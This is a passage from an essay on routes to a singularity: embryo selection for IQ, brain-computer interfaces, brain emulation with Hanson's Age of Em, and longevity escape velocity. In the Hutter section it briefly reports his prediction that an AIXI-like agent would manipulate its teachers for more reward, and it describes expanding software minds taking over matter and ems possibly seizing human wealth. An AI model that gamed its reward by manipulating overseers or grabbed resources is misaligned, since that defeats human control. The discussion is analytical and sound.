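Embryo selection is the biological route that companies already sell. In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and transfer one. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents who want a child with a higher IQ then choose the embryo with the highest score for that trait.

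The expected gain over the average embryo is

expected gain = i × σ

where i is the selection intensity and σ is the spread of predicted scores among siblings, measured as a standard deviation. The selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group exceeds the group's average, and for ten embryos it is about 1.54.

If a predictor explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points, in the whole population. Siblings vary less, because they inherit their genes from the same two parents. About half the genetic variance lies within families, so σ is 4.7 × √0.5, or about 3.4 points. Multiplying by 1.54 gives an expected gain of about 5 points.

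Kirkegaard, who supports the practice, describes the best predictor reported so far. It comes from the company Herasight and explains 16 percent of the variance in general cognitive ability in the UK Biobank, a large research database. The table shows the expected gain in IQ points for this predictor and two others.

| Embryos | 10% of variance | 16% of variance | 33% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
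| 2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 15.3 |

The last column agrees with *Embryo selection*, a long cost-benefit analysis. The analysis assumes that common genetic variants can explain 33 percent of the variance and puts the upper limit at 9 points for the best of ten embryos. The best predictor of 2016 would have gained about 3. Further progress will be hard because the gain rises only with the square root of the variance explained, so a predictor has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about 4 points with the current predictor.

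In practice the expected gain is smaller than the table suggests, because many embryos never lead to a birth. If only five of the ten could, the expected gain falls from 6.5 points to 4.9. The gain is also an average, and two siblings typically differ by about 12 IQ points, so a child picked as the best of ten would outscore an unselected sibling only about two times in three.

Polygenic scores may also partly reflect family background. Parents provide an upbringing as well as genes, so a variant that is common in richer families can appear to raise a trait when the cause is money or schooling. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores had this fault and that the remedy is to test scores on siblings, who grew up in the same family. If a fifth of the apparent effect of the 16 percent predictor came from family background, the gain from ten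 embryos would be 5.2 points. Most UK Biobank volunteers have European ancestry, and scores built from such data generally predict less well for people of other ancestries.

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* concludes that selection has limited use for continuous traits such as IQ. It is more favourable to selection against disease, where choosing the lowest-risk embryo could cut relative risk by nearly half with some current polygenic scores.

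Buyers have little protection against exaggerated claims. According to a February 2026 Live Science article, there is no agreed standard for when a score is accurate enough to use, companies have little obligation to disclose the studies behind their services, and misleading advertising rarely has consequences.

The practice also raises ethical objections. A UC Davis article for alumni and friends discusses it alongside the history of eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who has children. The article cites a report that some parents pay up to $50,000 for tests that include a promise to screen for IQ. Emily Klancher Merchant, an associate professor at the university, says technology elites in particular are using the tests and that many of them also campaign for higher birth rates. Supporters can reply that parents are making the choice, whereas governments imposed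 the worst eugenic policies. But the older way of thinking persists in Kirkegaard's response to the new predictor, which he welcomes as a sign that "maybe we aren't doomed by dysgenics", the supposed genetic decline of a population.

Even taken at face value, 6.5 points is less than half a standard deviation. It could matter to a child, and across a population it would greatly increase the number of people with very high scores, but it would not produce a mind beyond the present human range.

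### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns electrical activity in the brain into commands, or sends signals into the brain. Vinge suggested in his 1993 essay that a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second.

Implants tested in people have not yet reached the lower figure. In 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported that its first user had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Speech implants work at similar rates. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words per minute, with about one word in four wrong. The following year a team at the University of California, Davis reached about 97 percent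 accuracy at roughly 32 words per minute with a man with the same disease. In 2025 the Davis team gave him a synthetic voice that lagged his brain signals by about a fortieth of a second.

The table puts these rates on one scale, counting a word of English as about 6 bits.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Davis speech implant | 3 |
| Stanford speech implant | 6 |
| Neuralink's first user, moving a cursor | 8 |
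| Neuralink's engineers, using a mouse | 10 |
| Ordinary speech at 150 words per minute | 15 |
| Vinge's target for stroke patients | 100 |
| Vinge's estimate for the optic nerve | 1,000,000 |

These results are a great gain for someone who cannot speak or move, but they restore an ability most people have. A healthy person with a phone exchanges information with a computer at least as fast as someone using these implants. The implants also carry out what the user has already decided to say or do, so a faster one would improve communication without improving the thought behind it.

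The interfaces also have few users. Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people by September 2025. Kurzweil predicted in 2024 that within about a decade simple interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do.

Vinge foresaw why higher rates would be difficult. A link through the optic nerve would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast new channel to a brain without giving up an existing one would be far harder. He suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain forms, beginning with animal embryos. If that is the only way to do it, even the electronic route has to start before birth.

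### Why growing up limits the loop

More than twenty years must pass before an enhanced child can help design the next enhancement. An embryo chosen in 2026 might become a working scientist by about 2051. If each generation gained 6.5 IQ points and generations were 25 years apart, the total gain after a century would be 26 points. In the previous section's example, AI software doubled in efficiency after six months, and one 25-year human generation contains 50 such periods.

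More intelligent scientists could improve the predictors used to select embryos, but they could not shorten childhood. Childhood therefore limits this loop, just as the fixed time for making chips limits the speed explosion. Biologists might avoid part of the delay by making eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, which would allow several rounds of selection in the laboratory. The last embryo would still have to grow up, so the method would give one large jump in intelligence about every two decades.

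Yudkowsky made much the same point on the Extropians' list in 1998. He called enhancement a two-stage cycle because technology raises intelligence, which then improves the technology. An AI that rewrites itself needs only one stage. He wrote that enhanced specialists might write the last lines of an AI's code, "but we will not actually be the Singularity." He also thought that surgical methods would need years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy to be truly effective.

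The explosive phase Vinge had in mind therefore requires methods that work on adults. External tools do, but they are improving rapidly mainly because of progress in AI, so amplification seems more likely to accompany an intelligence explosion in machines than to start one.

### Whether the horizon moves with the observer

If people become more intelligent, forecasters improve along with the world they forecast. Kurzweil relies on this when he expects only unenhanced people to experience a rupture. In his 2024 book, he says that people will improve their minds fast enough to adapt.

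Chislenko proposed the term "Concept Horizon" in place of "singularity" because a horizon depends on the observer. It has many possible points of entry, and it keeps moving. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since hardly anyone has a working model of how modern technology and society affect each other. To them, a future with smarter people and machines would look about as confusing as the present.

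Michael Lorrey wrote in the list's discussion that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future", because people who approach it become more intelligent and can see further ahead. He thought it had already happened from the point of view of people in tribal societies, who would find the internet incomprehensible. Emmanuel Charpentier agreed and suggested that every field of knowledge might have its own horizon.

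A member who signed as den Otter objected that the arrival of superintelligence would be a real event with a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away. He also rejected Lorrey's comparison because people in different societies share the same basic human traits, even though they differ widely in what they know, while a superintelligence would be like an alien form of life. This objection is sound, since a child from any society can learn to use the internet. Lorrey's example therefore concerns people in Mark Twain's position, not the goldfish's.

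The disagreement about dates is mostly about wording. The first superhuman mind could appear on a particular day even if the limit of foresight still differed between observers. It matters more whether that limit would move further into the future.

In the earlier example, forecasts hold for 20 years and discovery then becomes a hundred times faster. If enhancement also let forecasters anticipate ten times as many discoveries, their forecasts would hold for only two years. The horizon would be ten times closer in years, even though forecasts covered ten times as many discoveries. It would move further away in years only if foresight improved by a larger factor than the pace of discovery.

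Enhanced forecasters would also live among other enhanced people. A chess player who gains 400 rating points can predict old opponents better, but not opponents who have gained as much. People who are all equally enhanced would probably find one another about as hard to predict as people do now. That fits Hanson's fog better than Vinge's wall, and gives little reason to hope that the future will become clear as it approaches.

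Vinge accepted that "horizon" would be a more accurate term than "singularity" for someone who became greater than human. He kept "singularity" partly because "horizon" implies that the same person travels towards it, and he doubted that personal identity would survive a large or fast enough change. Chislenko had noticed the same problem, which he called "death forward": even an improvement can look like destruction if it leaves nothing recognisable. He advised people to think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things. That may make the change easier to accept, but it does not help a person today predict what they will want at later stages of the process.

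### Who stays behind the horizon

The limit of prediction moves back only for people who keep becoming more intelligent. Lorrey expected civilisations incomprehensible to one another to exist side by side, with "niches and reservations" for those who fell behind. Den Otter replied that he was "not so sure." Charpentier admitted that the change would look like doom to him too if neither he nor his descendants had a part in it.

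How far behind people fall depends on how fast abilities improve and how quickly new methods spread. Suppose one group gets every advance five years after another group does. If abilities grow by 2 percent a year, the late group is always about 10 percent behind. If abilities double every year, the leaders are always 32 times as capable.

Sandberg made a related argument about genes in the 1998 symposium. Genetic improvements would create a lasting upper class only if they took longer than a human generation to spread, which he thought highly unlikely. Mobile phones in Sweden had gone from a toy of the rich to an ordinary possession in about a decade. Because biology is slow, everyone else has time to catch up. But embryo selection, unlike a phone, can't help someone already born. Vinge expected the divisions to cut across countries, perhaps "city block by city block".

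Kurzweil writes in the 2005 book that superhuman intelligences will seem like devoted servants to people who decline enhancement, and that looking after these people will take only a trivial part of the intelligences' power. This is a forecast about what greater minds will want, and Kurzweil supports it mainly by expecting them to respect their biological origins. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* argues that he is also too trusting about the nearer future, because he shows little concern that the states and wealthy individuals who pay for the technology might use it to entrench their own power.

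Enhanced people would begin with human aims, which would make their behavior easier to forecast than that of a machine whose aims nobody knows. But human aims are not always kind. Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but concluded that he could not say it was. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and Vinge thought that a mind built from nothing might be gentler than one descended from animals that fought to survive.

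## The virtual variant: minds run as software

An enhanced brain still runs at biological speed and takes about two decades to mature. In the virtual variant, people escape both limits by becoming software.

Writers also use "virtual" in a different sense, to describe people spending their lives in simulated worlds. Ecstadelic's *Nearing the Simulation Singularity*, for example, predicts a "Simulation Singularity" when simulated worlds become indistinguishable from the real one. People in such a world would still have ordinary brains that think and age at the usual rate and that nobody could copy. Forecasters would have to account for a new way of life, but they would still be predicting the behavior of familiar minds.

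Only uploading would add new kinds of minds, ones that can change speed, pause and multiply. Authors who treat the virtual variant as a route to a singularity generally mean uploading. The two ideas often appear together because an uploaded mind needs something to see and something to move. Kurzweil writes in his 2005 book, as quoted by the Philosophical Society, that a re-created mind "will need a body," and his options include virtual bodies in realistic virtual environments.

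### How uploading would work

An upload has to do more than behave like the original. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation if it gives them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation, and if asked about a childhood event the diary omits, it will probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

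The procedure they describe has five steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in the living brain, and switch some neurons on or off to see how the others respond.
2. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Programs trace every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
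4. Modellers write equations for the neurons and their connections, called synapses, and use the recordings to estimate quantities that the map lacks, such as the strength of each synapse.
5. They run the model in a real or simulated body, which supplies its senses and carries out its commands.

The second step destroys the brain. Philosophers dispute whether the person would survive as the software, but forecasters can mostly set that question aside, as Chalmers did with machine consciousness.

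### Where brain mapping stands

Researchers have complete connectomes only for very small animals. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest so far, a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord that a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published in September 2026.

| Map | Neurons | Connections | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | about 50 million | All |
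| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million | All |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million | About 0.2% |

The mouse sample has fewer neurons than the male fly but four times as many connections. A global team spent seven years on it, according to an Allen Institute podcast, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. By the time of the 2025 report, people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

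Checking the map is the most expensive part of mapping a brain. The male fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. That is one year for every 3,800 neurons, and at that rate the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million years. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million and checking the map another $7–21 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*.

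AI is cutting these costs quickly. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, and MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost about $86 billion, but the true figure would probably be higher because human neurons are much larger and more complicated than those of a fish larva, and so harder to trace.

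### What a working emulation still lacks

A connectome can't run as software without a model of how each neuron behaves. The usual shortcut, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in a September 2026 article, is to treat each neuron as a leaky container that fills as signals arrive, fires when it reaches a threshold, and then starts again. In a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, every neuron had the same properties. The strength of a connection was the number of synapses in it, positive or negative according to type, multiplied by one constant that the team found by trial and error. Even this crude model correctly predicted parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

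In March 2026 Eon Systems connected a model of this kind, with all 139,255 neurons of the female fly, to a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections with experience.

After the release of the male map, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and hardly used its vision. In other projects, the builders had added so much trainable software that the connectome made little difference.

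Flies are also an unusually favourable case because their brains are much alike and their wiring determines most of what they do. Learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. A map that gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength and timing, may therefore be enough to reproduce a fly's grooming but far from enough to preserve a person's memories. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even a minimal emulation must also include connections that grow and disappear, several kinds of cell, and the chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave, and no existing model comes close on every point.

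Computing power is a smaller obstacle. A model of a whole mouse brain with simple neurons would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, the capacity of four to seven of the largest current AI chips, although moving data between the chips would slow it down. Data from living brains is the scarcer resource. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and the record for mice is about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of the brain. Researchers can take as long as they need to scan dead tissue, but they have to record neurons while the animal is alive and without damaging what they measure.

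Uploading a person would therefore require inferring how most neurons behave from their shape and chemistry. Researchers hope to learn to do this in small animals, and Google's team has released a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the wiring of one zebrafish larva. If the inference works there, human uploading becomes mainly a matter of money and scanning time, but otherwise even a perfect map of a human brain would not be enough to build a mind.

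### A year in half a minute

If uploading does work, a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, like the prisoner Vinge imagined, would live through a subjective year in about 30 seconds.

| Speed | Real time for one subjective year | Subjective length of one real hour | Subjective length of one real day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human | 8.8 hours | 42 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 times human | 32 seconds | 114 years | 2,700 years |

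To the faster of these minds, a biological colleague who takes a minute to answer would seem to take almost two years, and a week-long laboratory experiment would seem to take about 19,000 years. Such a mind would find it natural to spend its life on mathematics, software or the company of similar minds, and would make little progress on anything that had to wait for cells to grow.

The example also separates two kinds of prediction horizon, one for a society's members and one for people outside it. Suppose that forecasts about a society hold for 20 years of its own time. If the whole society runs a million times faster, its members can still forecast 20 subjective years ahead, but for people outside, the same forecast holds for only ten and a half minutes.

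### Hutter's two observers

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagines a society of software minds, perhaps uploaded humans at first, whose computers keep getting faster. He uses "singularity" in the strict mathematical sense and asks who could observe one.

What outsiders see depends on how the computing grows. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into better and better computers until they reach the physical limit. Outsiders could at first record the society and replay it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their instruments would be too slow, so they could measure only coarse properties such as heat. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence, because it would look like an interesting physical process, rather like a black hole watched from a safe distance.

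In an outward explosion, the computers take over more and more matter while their efficiency stays the same. Outsiders would have to compete for resources with minds that are better at competing, and could at most flee. Hutter thinks the expansion would soon be too fast to escape, since in principle only the speed of light limits it. Outsiders would certainly notice the expansion, but they would see a disaster rather than a rise in intelligence.

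Hutter also argues from information theory that an advanced society may look more and more like noise from outside, because a society short of memory will compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. This is less persuasive than the argument from speed, since factories, power stations and messages meant for outsiders would not look like noise. Outsiders could also set the society hard problems and check the answers, as mathematicians checked the AI proofs of 2026 long before understanding them. They could follow its progress until they ran out of problems whose answers they could check.

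Insiders may notice even less. If the extra computing power speeds up all the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, a day's work still takes a virtual day. They can detect the change only if they can observe the outside world, which appears to get slower and slower.

Suppose the insiders' speed is 10/(10 − t) times human speed, where t is the number of years that have passed outside, so that it starts at human speed and becomes infinite in year 10. Insiders have then lived 23 years by year 9, 46 years by year 9.9 and 69 years by year 9.99. Outsiders could date the singularity to year 10, but insiders would never reach it, because they would have to live through infinitely many subjective years first. Hutter points out that this is the reverse of falling into a black hole, where the traveller arrives in a finite time while a distant observer sees the fall take forever.

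The extra computing power could instead go into adding more minds. No individual would then become faster or cleverer. The society as a whole might become cleverer, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear evidence that larger groups make better decisions. If computing power stays fixed, he finds an intelligence explosion implausible even if the software improves, whereas software-only models of AI research allow for one.

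Hutter admits that these cases are caricatures. A more realistic virtual society would contain minds of many speeds and abilities, and a slow member would notice a fast neighbour. His argument therefore shows that whether members would notice an explosion depends on who gets the extra computing power, a factor that the speed explosion calculation omits.

### Speed and intelligence

Running a mind faster doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent. If a mind and its surroundings speed up together, it makes the same decisions sooner. If only the mind speeds up, it has longer to think about each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve until it has extracted all it can from the information. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind knows more each time it acts but has less time to reflect.

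How much there is to gain beyond speed depends on whether intelligence has a ceiling. In noughts and crosses it does, since a child can learn to play perfectly and no superintelligence can play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game would take far too much computing.

For the world in general, Hutter uses a measure he developed with Shane Legg that scores every agent from 0 to 1 on how well it achieves goals across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but better and better machines could approach it.

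On this measure intelligence can't become infinite, but a change of scale can make it look as if it does. If I is the score and we plot 1/(1 − I), a rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 becomes a rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and the graph goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess, where a program that scores 0.9999 is only slightly better than one that scores 0.999. But he notes that in a society of near-perfect competitors a tiny advantage might decide who survives.

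Humans could be anywhere on the scale. If they are already near the top, the only limit on foresight is speed, and outsiders with good enough recorders could follow everything in slow motion. Like Chalmers, Hutter doubts that evolution stopped so close to a limit, but he says he cannot rule it out.

He makes some predictions about the society itself. Minds that want more computing power will tend to get it, and will crowd out minds that want other things. Over time the survivors should come to resemble AIXI, whose behaviour mathematicians can study now. He expects, for instance, that such an agent would manipulate its teachers into giving it more reward. Long before that, he thinks, lives would lose value as copies became easy to make, and people with a recent backup would take risks that nobody takes now. All these predictions assume free competition, which a world government, or a single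 mind in place of a society, would remove.

### Forecasting past the horizon

Hanson (2016) wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about the world after uploading, to try to show that foresight fades gradually, as he had earlier argued against Vinge. He assumes that emulations of human brains, which he calls ems, have become cheap, then repeatedly applies standard economics, physics and social science and combines the results into one consistent scenario. Where theory doesn't settle a detail, he picks the most likely value or the simplest.

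The wage forecast is the most straightforward. Suppose the hardware for one em costs $2 an hour and employers pay $40 an hour for its work. Anyone who makes another copy gains $38 an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage falls close to $2. Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once ems from around 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. Biological humans could not earn a living at such wages. They would be comfortable retirees, living on land, shares and patents they owned before the change.

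Hanson's conditions are competitive markets and light regulation. In a passage that Econlib reprints, he adds that enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and that they must not have organised to avoid competing with one another. A union of all the copies of the best programmer could keep wages up as long as no rival was nearly as good.

He also predicts where ems would live. Most would run at about 1,000 times human speed and could hold a natural conversation only within about 15 kilometres, because signals from further away would take too long to arrive. Most ems would therefore crowd into a few dense, hot cities. By the same rule, minds a million times faster than ours would have to stay within 15 metres of each other. This prediction is probably the safest in the book, because it relies more on the speed of light than on anyone's motives.

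Hanson's boldest forecast is that the economy would double about every month, and so grow 4,096-fold in a year. As in his earlier economic model, the main reason is that factories could make workers to meet demand, and the speed of ems' thoughts contributes little. He estimates the doubling time in two ways. The first is based on a 3D printer that could make half its own parts in about three days, and so could copy itself in one to five weeks, depending on how long the other half took. The second is based on history. Hutter cites Hanson's figures, in which the economy doubled every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. If growth next speeds up as much as it did with farming, the doubling time falls to about 20 days, and if as much as it did with industry, to three months. Two past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and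 Hanson calls this a weak clue.

### Objections to The Age of Em

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a review for Econlib (2016), calls monthly doubling of the economy the craziest claim in Hanson's book. He argues that zoning laws, scarce materials and a shortage of suitable sites would each slow growth, and that people would have to do any essential job that ems did badly, at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Production can grow only as fast as its slowest essential step, so a printer that copies itself in a week doesn't show how fast an economy that also needs mines and permits could grow. Hanson's forecast, however, requires only one place on Earth to remove most of these obstacles.

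Caplan's objection about selection is a deeper challenge to Hanson's method. Hanson predicts how ems will behave from how people usually behave, yet he expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. If they did, most of what the book says about love, religion and politics would be wrong, because it describes average or successful people.

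Hanson and Caplan also disagree about cruelty. Hanson reasons that employers rarely use pain today, so it must be a poor way to motivate skilled workers. Caplan answers that free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not, worked under threat of execution. Hanson's summary of the book contains a partial reply, which is that a slave-owner has almost nothing to gain when wages are close to the cost of hardware. But a real pattern can still mislead forecasters who overlook a condition it depends on, in this case workers' freedom to quit.

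The human retirees may be less secure than Hanson hopes. He expects ems to respect human property because both groups would depend on the same laws and financial system. Caplan replies that ems live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, he puts the chance of it happening in a given human year at around 40 percent, which implies about 100 generations per year. He admits that his own point about selection suggests a lower risk, since docile workaholics don't revolt.

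Hanson's forecast also largely ends with the em era, which he expects to last only a year or two by the calendar, or a thousand years or more for a typical em. The forecast depends on his assumption that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them, beyond a limited set of tweaks. Ems therefore keep human aims and habits, and the social science of humans still applies. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) calls the assumption that human-level intelligence stays hard to understand one of the most uncertain in Hanson's book. Once someone can rebuild an em into a different kind of mind, forecasters face Vinge's problem again.

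In hindsight, Hanson's weakest assumption was that ems would arrive before other kinds of AI were halfway to human ability. By December 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at leading laboratories and proving famous conjectures, while the most complete brain model put in a body was that of a fly, and it had no memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. If uploading ever arrives, AI will probably already be doing much of the economy's work. Hanson's argument about wages would still apply then, because companies can copy a trained AI as easily as he imagined them copying an em, but his chapters on marriage, clans and retirement would not, since they are about workers who were once people.

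## The escape-velocity variant: life expectancy rising faster than age

In the escape-velocity variant, people keep their own minds and bodies, and medicine keeps the bodies working. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey told a conference in New York that success would make uploading unnecessary, since "squishy stuff will be fine," according to The New Atlantis (2009). Condorcet had already written in the 1790s that lifespans might lengthen without any fixed limit. De Grey later worked out how fast medicine would have to improve for this to happen.

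### Repairing damage faster than it builds up

*Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), an article in *PLoS Biology*, treated ageing as damage that the body's normal chemistry leaves in cells and tissues. De Grey sorted the damage into seven categories and proposed therapies for each. Other researchers were mostly looking for drugs that slow the damage. Such a drug does little for a 60-year-old, who already has 60 years of damage, whereas a repair could return that person to an earlier condition.

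The first repairs would not have to be very effective. De Grey supposed that they lengthen healthy life by 30 percent. Starting from 70 healthy years, that adds about 21 years, during which researchers could develop a second generation of therapies that adds another 30 percent. The next three gains of 30 percent would add about 27, 36 and 46 years, so each generation of researchers would have more time than the last.

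A simple model of damage leads to the same conclusion. Suppose damage builds up steadily and becomes fatal at the level an untreated person reaches at age 80. If doctors can repeatedly remove half of every kind of damage, the half they cannot remove reaches the fatal level at 160. The fatal age rises to 320 if they can remove three quarters, and to 800 if they can remove 90 percent.

The model assumes that therapies remove part of every kind of damage. De Grey acknowledged the difficulty with this assumption in a 2006 talk, *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (de Grey, 2007), saying that "we are only as strong as our weakest link." If doctors could completely repair six of the seven kinds of damage but the seventh was fatal by 95, nobody would live much past 95.

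The argument therefore depends on the list of categories being complete. The biologist Bret Weinstein denies that it is complete in *Stop Making SENS* (Weinstein), a response to de Grey's research programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). Weinstein accepts only one of the programme's five central claims, that people who did not age would probably live more than 1,000 years.

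### The arithmetic of the threshold

Suppose a person has 30 years left to live and medicine adds g years to that figure each year. The remaining time then shrinks by 1 − g years each year, so the person lives another 30/(1 − g) years.

| Gain per calendar year (g) | How long 30 years last |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years |
| 0.25 | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 60 years |
| 0.9 | 300 years |
| 0.99 | 3,000 years |
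| 1 | No limit |

Most of the benefit comes when g is close to the threshold of 1. Raising g from 0 to 0.5 adds 30 years, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2,700. At g = 1 the formula divides by zero. As with 1/(10 − t) in the opening section, the infinity is a sign that the model has left something out.

The formula assumes that people die exactly when their expected years run out, and that g stays constant for decades and is equal at every age. But people face some risk of dying every year, and de Grey defined his threshold by that risk. At the ages when most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10 percent a year, a person's own risk would stop rising. De Grey called this rate of reduction "actuarial escape velocity". The table follows someone who has a 1 percent risk of dying at 60.

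| Yearly fall in the risk at each age | Risk at 75 | Risk at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

De Grey complained that economists writing about longer lives had not considered falls of more than 2 percent a year.

If the two effects cancel exactly, this person's annual risk of death stays at 1 percent and they live another 100 years on average. Someone whose risk stops rising at 0.1 percent, roughly the level of a person in their thirties in a rich country, lives another 1,000 years on average, but one in ten such people would die within about 105 years and half within 693. Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* compares ageless people to radioactive atoms. If their half-life is 500 years, someone aged 500 has an even chance of living another 500 years, and so does someone aged 1,000.

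People's age when they reach the threshold therefore matters greatly. Those who get the first therapies barely in time would spend many frail years at high risk, while people slightly younger would never become frail. De Grey concluded that if death rates fell by 10 percent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

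The phrase "escape velocity" comes from physics, and writers on space settlement generally use it literally. If we ignore air resistance, an object that leaves the Earth's surface at about 11.2 kilometres per second never falls back, even without further thrust. Mark Dery's 1996 book *Escape Velocity* applied the phrase to computer culture. De Grey's use differs from the physicist's because people at his threshold need further progress every year. If research stopped, their risk would start rising again. He compares them to someone who has jumped off a cliff and is using jet propulsion to stay up.

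### The Methuselarity

By 2009 the threshold had a second name, the "Methuselarity", after Methuselah, who lives to 969 in the Bible. In Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* (2009), de Grey credits the name to someone else and calls the idea similar to the singularity, "though subtly different."

Vinge expected progress to keep accelerating once greater minds drove it. After the Methuselarity, by contrast, medicine could improve more and more slowly and people would still stay ahead of ageing. In the damage model, doctors who can already remove half the damage have until their patients are 160 to learn to remove three quarters, and then another 160 years to reach seven eighths.

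At the New York conference de Grey claimed that therapies double in power every 42 years, which he considered more than fast enough. Suppose that doctors can remove half of a person's damage at 60, and that the share they can't remove halves every 42 years. After treatment at 60, the person has as much damage as an untreated person of 30. After treatment at 102, they have as much as an untreated person of about 26, and at 144, as much as one of 18. The calculation works, but nobody had a rejuvenation therapy for people in 2009, so de Grey had no record of such therapies from which to estimate the 42 years.

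### Kurzweil's dates and the life tables

De Grey has been fairly cautious about dates. In 2004 he thought effective therapies for people were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. In 2006 he gave a 50 percent chance of reaching the threshold within 25 or 30 years (by 2031 to 2036) if research was well funded for the first ten years.

Kurzweil expects it sooner. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he said in 2024 that by 2029 "diligent" people will get back a full year for every year that passes, and more than a year after that. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) quotes a heading from Kurzweil's 2024 book that puts the date at "around 2030". In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40, but it could not.

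Measured gains in life expectancy are far below the threshold. Over the 160 years to about 2002, the highest national life expectancy for women rose by three months a year, or g = 0.25. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Until the mid-2000s, men gained about 100 days a year and women about 72. By 2018–19 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days, so g was about 0.15 for men and 0.10 for women. At those rates, a remaining life expectancy of 30 years would last about 35 years for a man and 33 for a woman. To reach the threshold, gains would have to be nearly seven times as fast for men and ten times as fast for women.

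In the regions where people live longest, gains in life expectancy hardly slowed over the period, so Bonnet and colleagues think further progress is possible. But even the record-holding regions gained only about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women.

S. Jay Olshansky, a specialist in the limits of lifespan, and three colleagues concluded in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century. They defined it as a gain of about 0.3 years per year, less than a third of de Grey's threshold. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, they studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains had slowed markedly since 1990. On average, 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born now are expected to reach 100.

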